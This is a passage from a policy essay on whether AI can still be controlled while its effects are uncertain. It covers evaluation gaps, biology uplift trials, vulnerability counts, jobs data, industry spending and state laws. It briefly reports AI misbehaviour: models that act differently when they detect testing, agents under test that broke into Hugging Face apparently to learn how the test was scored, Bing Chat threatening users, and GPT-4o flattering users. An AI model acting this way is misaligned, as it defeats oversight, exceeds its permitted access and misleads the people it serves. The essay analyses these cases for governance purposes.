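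Time-consistency doesn't solve this problem either. It means that a regulator acting in society's interest would have no reason to abandon the speed limit, but a legislature under pressure from a large industry could still abolish the limit or replace the regulator. The models therefore address the information problem much more than the power problem, which they largely assume away.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, in hindsight, a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models had been premature. They argued that more powerful models had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. They added that policy might not materialise "even if warranted", and left open who should set a speed limit and how anyone would enforce it.

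## How much can be known about AI's effects while it is still easy to change?

Whether a government should restrict AI now or wait depends partly on how soon better evidence will arrive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this choice the "evidence dilemma". It arises because AI is improving quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

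The evidence dilemma is narrower than Collingridge's, because Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about the harm people may suffer while waiting for evidence, rather than about AI becoming harder to change. That harm could occur even if the technology were easy to abandon, so their dilemma is mostly a version of the information problem.

### Tests before release

A model is easiest to change before it is released, so a test that revealed its effects at that stage would solve much of the information problem. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests can't do this because of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

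Some tests measure the wrong thing, because a model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly through shortcuts that would not help with a real problem. Other tests miss harms that appear only when people use the model. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

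Tests often overstate how much practical help a model gives, but they may also miss dangerous abilities.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies, whose risks depend heavily on what people do with them. He warns that a single name for many activities attracts both extravagant promises and horrific predictions, and hides the differences between the actual risks. This description fits "AI" better than it fits a particular model, which has a maker and a release date. A government can specify which model it means, but it can't list the model's uses in advance, because people apply the same few models in healthcare, finance, education and many other fields.

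How much people know about AI's effects depends on the area, because the evidence on biology, software security and jobs has reached very different stages.

### Biology: a careful answer about older models

Many researchers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. They had to decide before anyone had run a large experiment on whether AI helps novices with real laboratory work.

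*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

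Too few people in either group finished for this to show that AI was useless. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results best fit a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

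Specialists and people with good forecasting records had predicted that 27 percent of the trial's AI group and 12 percent of the other group would finish, but they overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them. A government that relied on expert opinion in early 2025 would have expected AI to more than double the success rate.

The result was already dated when it appeared on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants had little time to use it, and developers released several stronger models between the trial's end and publication. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The control group's result should stay useful for longer, since it shows how hard the work is without AI. The planners had assumed that almost 19 percent of that group would finish, and the next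 team can use a more realistic figure to plan a larger trial.

### Software security: good counts, unclear meaning

Evidence about software came much faster because organisations were already numbering each newly published security flaw, so nobody had to design a trial to see the change. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the 2025 total. VulnCheck, the security company behind the count, says that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

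A software flaw does no harm if nobody attacks it, and finding and repairing one makes software safer. By VulnCheck's count, attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the figure for flaws discovered by AI was about 1 percent in July. If the overall share stays at 1.4 percent while the number of recorded flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

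Other counts differ. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Talos, a security research unit of the technology company Cisco. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports Google's figures.

| Who counted | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than doubled from 2025 to 2026 | A steady share, so the number roughly doubled |
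| Talos | Up 105 percent in a year | Additions to the US government's list up 37 percent |
| Google | From 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's figures imply about two-thirds more exploited flaws per month than in 2025. Talos's figures imply that the share of flaws exploited fell by about a third. All three sets of figures suggest that the number of exploited flaws is rising, but they differ on how fast, partly because their definitions of exploitation differ. All three may also be too low, since some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

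It is also unclear whether AI will make software safer in the end. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, in which case 2026 would look like a year of large and useful clean-up. Google's researchers think attackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws that software makers have announced and fixed, but for which users have not yet installed the repair. Microsoft published 1,415 security notices in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, and every customer now has to decide which repairs to install first. This evidence arrived within months, but it measures the number of flaws found much better than the harm.

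### Jobs: a gap without a known cause

Governments count jobs carefully too, but they can't observe how many there would have been without AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The groups estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

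The estimate compares actual employment of about 31.9 million with a projected 33.4 million. The gap would disappear if projected growth in white-collar employment after 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower. The researchers name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. Both took effect at about the time AI chatbots became popular, so their effects are hard to separate from AI's.

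In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is some evidence that AI is the cause, although the same industries may also have hired unusually many people during the pandemic, which could also explain the drop.

Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, took another approach in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do. In the occupations that used AI most, they found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable effect on employment. The two studies' findings may both be correct, since they cover different workers and Edlich and Slok's data stop a year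 earlier. But if employers respond to AI by paying people less, a government that tracks only the number of jobs will miss the effect.

A randomised trial can't settle how AI affects a whole economy. Nobody can withhold AI from half of a country's employers for several years, and even if someone could, the two halves would compete for the same customers and workers, so AI would affect both.

### Each new model renews the ignorance

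Collingridge expected knowledge of a technology to build up over time, but some knowledge of AI goes out of date whenever developers release a better model.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and a good study takes eight months from first participant to publication, roughly as long as the biology trial took. If researchers start studying each model on the day it is released, each study comes out two months after the next model's release. The latest published evidence is therefore always one or two models behind. If researchers could finish in four months, they would have evidence about the current model for two months out of every six.

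Evidence about an old AI model is still useful if the new model resembles it. Parson observes that knowledge about complex systems such as reactors is weakest just after a significant innovation, and improves as operators gain experience with a stable design. AI models seldom stay the same long enough for people to gain that experience. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person half an hour, up from a limit of under ten minutes a year earlier. A study of the earlier agents could not have observed the effects of giving agents the longer jobs.

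One advantage of this renewal is that each new model has its own early stage, when its developer can still retrain it or decide not to release it. A company can use what it learns from one model on the next, which the makers of a dam or a motorway can't easily do. But the businesses and habits built around earlier models carry over to new ones, so dependence on AI can keep growing while knowledge about it goes out of date.

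Evidence sometimes comes from an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

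Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that agents act on their own in ways that make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The break-in was an actual case of such harm, but one incident gives little idea of how often others happen. People also learn only about incidents that somebody notices and reports, and Bengio and colleagues say that poor reporting makes it hard to judge how well developers' precautions work.

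### What do developers know that governments don't?

Some of the information needed to judge AI's effects is unknown even to AI developers. They can't always predict what a new model will do before they train it, and they often can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so forcing them to publish everything they know would not provide this information.

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did in their own tests. They also have models that are more capable than the ones they sell, so they may see a new ability well before any outsider can. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons for withholding some of this information, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But withholding it can also prevent outsiders from checking safety measures. For instance, researchers have found that removing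 certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge. An auditor who can't see the data can't tell whether a company has done this.

Outsiders can't easily study AI's effects for themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so no university can repeat the work to check it. Developers also have the best records of how people use AI. Edlich and Slok could study real use only because Anthropic publishes some of its data.

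Companies may also avoid learning about problems or recording them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice that warns firms against describing product dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could later show the document to a jury. They also cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it. Several governments have begun to require more disclosure, but most requirements are too new for anyone to know how much they will reveal.

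### Is missing evidence a reason to wait?

Casper and colleagues think people too often use a lack of evidence as an excuse for doing nothing. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues compare such statements with arguments against regulating tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

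They add that scientists sometimes predict damage before anyone can detect it. A prediction led people to look for damage to the ozone layer. Similarly, researchers warned that AI might help novices in biology, and early studies projected large effects on jobs, before anyone could measure either effect. The information problem is therefore milder for AI than it was for CFCs, whose danger nobody suspected for forty years. But researchers were better able to predict which effects AI would have than how large they would be, as the biology trial showed. A government needs some idea of an effect's size to know how much a restriction is worth.

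Casper and colleagues deal with this by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules limit how developers work, for example by requiring them to register their largest models, let outsiders assess the risks or report serious incidents. Poor evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence. In the formal models of when to act, people learn by waiting or by using the technology. Casper and colleagues in effect add a third way to learn, by requiring the people who have the information to disclose it.

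The comparison with tobacco is less convincing. It shows that an industry can ask for more evidence in bad faith, but not that everyone who asks for it is acting in bad faith. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the people who urged delay turned out to be wrong. One of their main targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, five of whom had business ties that the article did not disclose. But the article demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and it too called for a registry and incident reporting. Its critics mainly object that it was vague about what regulators should do. Bommasani and Casper both later worked on the International AI Safety Report.

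Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, because it is only that a few companies might have to fill in unnecessary forms. Independent risk assessments would be more of a burden, and companies fear that what they reveal will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that a democracy should not protect itself from information about the products it uses. That is a good answer to the companies' fear, but whether the assessments are worth the burden depends on whether they reveal anything useful, and the evaluation gap is a reason to doubt that they always will.

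Such rules could reveal more about some effects than others. Incident reports could show quite quickly whether break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are rare. Developers' records could help biologists choose which models to test next. But even with complete records of how people use AI, economists would still have to guess how many workers employers would have hired without it.

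## How hard has AI become to change by the end of 2026?

While researchers try to measure AI's effects, companies are building equipment and gaining customers, which may make those effects hard to undo. Five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and were on course to invest 75 percent more in 2026, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That would bring the 2026 total to at least $700 billion. Their investment now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production, according to the agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

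Some changes to AI would make much of this equipment useless, but others would hardly affect it, so AI is not as thoroughly entrenched as sums like these make it look.

### What the data centres make hard to change

Data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that their consumption will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be around 3 percent of world electricity demand. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 put the 2030 figure at 1,000. Each AI task needs far less power than it used to, but total consumption keeps rising because more people use AI and some newer uses, such as agents, need a lot of energy.

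Data centres are less rigid than Britain's old coal railways, where wagons, terminals and shunting yards all had to match. A data centre can run a carefully tested model as easily as an untested one, and the same chips can usually run a model trained by a new method. A rule about how developers train or test models would therefore leave most of the investment intact, but a rule that cut the total amount of computing would not, and its cost would rise as more data centres were built.

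Chips lose their value quickly, which makes a pause expensive but also limits how long the commitment lasts. Suppose half of the $700 billion goes on chips that will be worthless after five years. They lose about $70 billion of value a year whether or not anyone uses them, so each idle month costs almost $6 billion, and their owners have a strong reason to fight a pause. But chips last a much shorter time than buildings and power lines, so the owners must decide every few years whether to spend the money again, and a government that wanted less computing could restrict the replacements.

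Data centres could also produce something like Collingridge's hedging circle, since a company that builds too many will want to put AI into products whose users never asked for it. But unlike the electricity planners Collingridge studied, these companies have shareholders who can lose patience, and the IEA expects the pace of building to depend partly on market sentiment. Many ordinary Americans are also exposed to the market, because their retirement funds own the kind of technology shares that lost more than $2 trillion in value two days after the November 2026 elections, as NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) explains.

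### A billion users, and one model they wanted back

More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but we can't judge from this how hard it would be to stop using it. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, Decrypt reported. Its engineers could presumably go back to writing the code themselves, though more slowly. That would become harder if companies stopped training new programmers, so a long fall in entry-level hiring would make AI harder to give up, as well as hurting people looking for jobs.

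Switching from one model to another is much easier than giving up AI. Typists gained from learning QWERTY because every office used it, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter gains little from other people using the same one. Programmers can use services such as OpenRouter to send the same request to different companies' models. Arthur's increasing returns apply more to AI as a whole, and to the few companies that can afford to train the best models, than to any single model.

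But some users become attached to a particular model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users complained, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, and it returned within a week.

This looks like a small case of user entrenchment, but it did not last. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but the company went ahead, so their resistance had delayed the model's retirement by about six months.

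The episode is more worrying if people grow fond of a quality that makes a model unreliable, because its developer then loses customers by correcting it. People liked GPT-4o partly for its warmth, and in the experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training models to be warmer also made them less accurate. OpenAI had already faced a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people. It withdrew the update within days, when hardly anyone had had time to get used to the flattery.

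### Rivalry with China

Opponents of restrictions often argue that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes that "realist" writers commonly describe AI as an arms race between the West and China. He adds that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Collingridge thought this kind of competition could entrench a technology.

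The strength of the argument depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that holds back alone gets 0. If racing alone brings 4, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. If it brings only 2, perhaps because an accident would hurt the winner too, a country does better by holding back if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. People who agree about China's intentions can therefore disagree about restraint because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

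The argument also works better against some rules than others. A limit on the size of models might make a country lose its lead, but a duty to report accidents would hardly slow anyone down. And China already has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots, while the United States has none specifically for AI, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026).

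### Money in the 2026 elections

Callander expects a growing industry to gain enough political power to block rules it dislikes, and the November 2026 US elections were an early test of this. AI groups spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). They spent it through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money directly to candidates.

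The money came from two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Olson's argument about small groups with a lot at stake depends on those groups wanting the same thing, but these two networks spent much of their money against each other.

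They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The race took about two-fifths of the networks' primary spending, going by the figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

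After that the networks became cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most on a Senate seat in South Carolina, where its affiliates put $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

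The cryptocurrency industry, Callander's example, also did badly. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of the network's influence came from fear, and that politicians now have less reason to fear it.

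One bad year doesn't prove that the AI industry is politically weak. The five big technology companies invest $700 billion a year, or about $80 million an hour, which is roughly what all the AI super PACs spent on the election. The industry could afford to spend far more next time. Political spending also tends to work better on technical questions that few voters follow, and by November 2026 many voters were following this one.

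### The attempts to override state laws

American states have passed most of the country's AI rules, so the industry's allies have tried to get the federal government to override them. In 2025 House Republicans approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Republican lawmakers tried again with similar language in November 2025, as *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports.

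President Trump then acted without Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main steps. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a group of government lawyers solely to challenge state AI laws, and denied certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

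In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled or the law had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, because the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

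Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws have lost ground. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden some of these laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By 19 November, one of its two sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, wanted to keep any state law that was more protective than the federal one.

These defeats are weaker evidence of public control than they look. Congress passes few laws of any kind, which protects state rules from being overridden but also helps explain why no federal law covers the most capable models. The industry has found it much easier to block new federal rules than to remove existing state ones.

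### What voters did

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. On 3 November, some voters could act on their opinion through 41 local ballot measures about data centres in 10 states. They favoured restrictions or bans in all but one of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, several towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

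Some candidates won state-wide office on the issue. In Texas, the new Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, had asked her opponent to halt data-centre construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. The new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end the state's data-centre tax exemption, whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

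The result of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Some of the measures were only advisory. The bans on new sites don't close the more than 200 data centres already running in Ohio, and a company turned away by one town may build in the next. Neighbours of a proposed data centre are also better placed than opponents of a technology usually are, because they are a small group who each have a lot to lose from noise or pressure on the water supply, while most of the people who would benefit live far away and don't vote there.

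Cincinnati rejected speed governors in 1923, whereas Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres. But governors would have slowed every motorist in the city, while nobody lost access to a chatbot because of Piqua's ban. American voters have yet to decide on an AI measure that would take away something they use every day. If they did, the billion users might oppose it as motorists opposed governors.

### Did control get harder as the industry grew?

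If entrenchment explains most of what has happened, attempts to control AI should have worked best in the early 2020s and steadily less well since. The table lists the better-known attempts in Europe and the United States.

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes a general AI law | Adopted in 2024 after late changes to cover models like ChatGPT |
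| March 2023 | Open letter asks for a pause in training the largest models | No pause |
| October 2023 | US executive order puts some requirements on developers | Next president rescinded it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Several countries founded safety institutes; the 2025 summit dropped "safety" from its name |
| May 2024 | Colorado law on high-risk uses of AI | Weaker replacement in May 2026 |
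| August 2024 | California legislature passes a safety bill for the largest models | Governor vetoed it in September |
| September 2025 | California law on safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, a similar law | Signed after changes that brought it closer to California's |
| November 2026 | Local votes on data centres | Restrictions favoured in 40 of 41 |
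| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face | Undecided |

Attempts to control AI in 2023 and 2024 mostly failed or did not last. Those since September 2025 have done better, even though the industry was much larger by then. Elections partly explain the difference. The executive order ended because a new president took office, and Trahan's proposal to protect stronger state laws came two weeks after the Democrats won the midterms.

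Events also prompted governments to act. Hadfield describes how the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 led to the safety summits, the American executive order and last-minute revisions of the European law. ChatGPT made AI visible to people who had never thought about it, though it had not caused a disaster. California sued OpenAI about four months after the break-in. But the California and New York laws of 2025 did not follow any single accident.

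Ten attempts are too few to settle the question, and a different list might give a different result. Legislators also learn which bills can pass, so later attempts may have succeeded because they were less ambitious. In California and Colorado, the rules that survived require much less of developers than the ones that failed. California's vetoed bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The law that passed a year later mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado replaced a duty of care with a requirement to provide notices.

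This fits Collingridge better than a simple count of successes and failures. He said late control is costly, which implies that rules that cost the industry little should still pass as it grows, while expensive ones fail. The local votes are an exception, since losing a site can cost a company a lot. But most of them stop projects before anything is built, when Collingridge thought control was easiest.

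### Does visible harm create support faster than interests can block it?

A rival explanation is that control depends mainly on whether people can see the harm. As an industry expands, it gains power, but it also annoys or injures more people, and they may overcome its resistance to control.

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) applies a version of this argument to international institutions. He writes that major changes in them require a crisis, citing the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He considers the Montreal Protocol unusually swift, and takes climate change as evidence that even a well-understood harm may not be enough to prompt change if it arrives slowly. His list shows that major change often follows a crisis, but because it leaves out crises that produced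 no lasting institution, it can't be used to estimate how often crises lead to major change.

The rival explanation fits the evidence on data centres well. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, voters were blocking them despite the industry's money. Campaigners against leaded petrol waited half a century for comparable success. People can see a data centre from the road and can tell that it is noisy without a scientific study.

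Few of AI's other suspected effects are so obvious. Economists can't yet say how many of the missing white-collar jobs are due to AI, so voters can be worried without knowing what to ask for. An engineered disease would become visible only after people had started to die. If control depends on visible harm, society will control AI's nuisances well but respond late to its rare disasters, whether or not the industry is powerful.

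Recent statements by the heads of the largest developers complicate both explanations. Collingridge expected people with a stake in a technology to defend it, but in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and his counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. These calls warrant some caution because, as Chesterman observes, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. If the companies support a bill that would cost them money, their calls will be much stronger evidence against the power problem.

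So far, the rival explanation accounts better for where AI will be built, and the power problem accounts better for what the law requires of developers. Neither has been tested much on restrictions on how people use AI.

### What is entrenched and what is still open

| Part of AI | How hard to change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in general | Very hard | More than a billion users, with many products to choose from |
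| Position of the largest firms | Hard | Few others can pay for the computing |
| Data centres already running | Hard | Owners have spent the money, and bans cover new sites |
| New data centres | Moderate | Towns can refuse them, but companies can go elsewhere |
| A particular model | Easy for its developer, unless it has published the weights | Users can switch to another model |
| Training practices | Fairly easy for developers | They train new models every few months |
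| Rules for releasing models | Open in the United States | No federal law sets them |

The large firms' position is less secure than the general use of AI. A court could break up a company, or a cheaper way of training models could let in new competitors, and people would still use AI much as before. Americans likewise kept driving when individual carmakers went bankrupt.

Developers control most of the things that are easiest to change. Chesterman observes that a few private companies make many of the important decisions about the most capable models, including what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT at once because it ran the service itself. A federal regulator would have to find a law that allowed it to order a model's withdrawal, and without a national register it might not know that the model existed. California's case against OpenAI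 may show how much a state can do with existing laws.

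## Can a technology be kept correctable as it spreads?

Since mistakes about new technologies are unavoidable, Collingridge wanted the technologies to be corrigible, so that people could find mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. OpenAI did roughly this when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and withdrew it within days. But keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and some mistakes do most of their damage before anyone can correct them.

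### Deciding without a forecast

Deciding under ignorance is harder than deciding under ordinary uncertainty. An insurer of a new kind of ship has to guess the probabilities but can list most of the outcomes, whereas someone approving CFCs in 1930 could not have listed damage to the ozone layer. More research may reduce this ignorance but can't be relied on to end it, because full information is only available about the past, as Horner argues in applying Collingridge's ideas to computing.

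Collingridge applied Popper's view of science to decisions, so he thought a good decision was one that critics can test and its makers can reverse. Horner adds that people can't prove their values right either, so values should stay open to criticism too.

Lindblom, the other main influence on Collingridge, thought small steps work best when the groups they affect keep responding to one another, because each group notices mistakes the others would miss. The steps can still add up to a large change.

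### What makes a mistake easy to undo?

Besides corrigibility, Collingridge used three overlapping terms for what he wanted:

- Controllability is how quickly and cheaply people can steer a technology in another direction, whether or not they have found a particular mistake.
- Flexibility is how many other courses a decision leaves open.
- Insensitivity to error is how little people lose by choosing wrongly, compared with what the right choice would have brought.

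All four depend on the response time, which is how long people take to discover a mistake and remedy it. Most also depend on the control cost, which is the cost of applying the remedy. Suppose a mistake does £5 million of harm a year. If people take six years to notice and correct it, they lose £30 million plus the control cost, compared with £5 million plus the control cost if they take one year. To shorten the response time, they have to pay for monitoring, which Collingridge described as continuous "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error".

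The same technology can involve some mistakes that are easy to correct and others that are not. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes what happened after American fruit growers began spraying their trees with arsenic compounds in the late nineteenth century. Beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists confirmed the cause by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying the tree as usual. By the 1890s, advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and the growers quickly followed this advice.

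But arsenic was also building up in the soil. By the 1920s some orchards contained more than forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. Arsenic from old spraying was still damaging rice crops in parts of the Mississippi Valley when Morone and Woodhouse wrote. Growers could stop spraying at any time but could not easily remove the arsenic already in the soil.

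### Small power plants and large ones

Collingridge believed people could rank two technologies by these criteria without forecasting their effects. Electricity supply was one of his main examples. Suppose planners expect to need another 1,000 megawatts in ten years. They can build one large plant or ten small ones, and the small ones cost 20 percent more for the same output.

| | One large plant | Ten small plants |
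|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 8 years | 2 years |
| Smallest possible order | £2 billion | £240 million |
| Total cost if they need 1,000 megawatts | £2 billion | £2.4 billion |
| Total cost if they need only 400 megawatts | £2 billion | £960 million |

The planners must order the large plant by year 2 but can wait until year 8 to order the small ones. If they see by then that they will need only 400 megawatts, they order four small plants and save more than £1 billion. They can also rank the options without knowing why demand might fall short, because they know from the start that the small plants take less time to build and commit less money at once. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy was unknown.

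Large projects also often fail to deliver the savings that justify their size. A 2025 study covered 662 energy projects in 83 countries, according to Boston University. The nuclear plants in the study cost on average 102.5 percent more than planned, as pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) reports. If the large plant in the example overran by that much, it would cost £4.05 billion. The ten small plants would then be cheaper even if the planners needed all the power, unless the small plants overran by more than about 69 percent. Day reports that the study's projects larger than 1,561 megawatts had a significantly higher risk of rising costs.

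Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2016), in *Big Is Fragile*, reach a similar view using data on 245 large dams. They accept that building big can lower the cost per unit of output, but argue that large investments are so exposed to surprises over long years of planning, construction and use that the losses can exceed those savings.

These studies are mostly about whether projects make economic sense, which is only part of what worried Collingridge. Small units also have a drawback when the danger is an accident. According to Parson, nuclear power has a good safety record partly because a few competent organisations ran the plants. A country with ten times as many plants might find each one easier to close, but its inspectors would have more to watch.

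### How much flexibility is worth buying?

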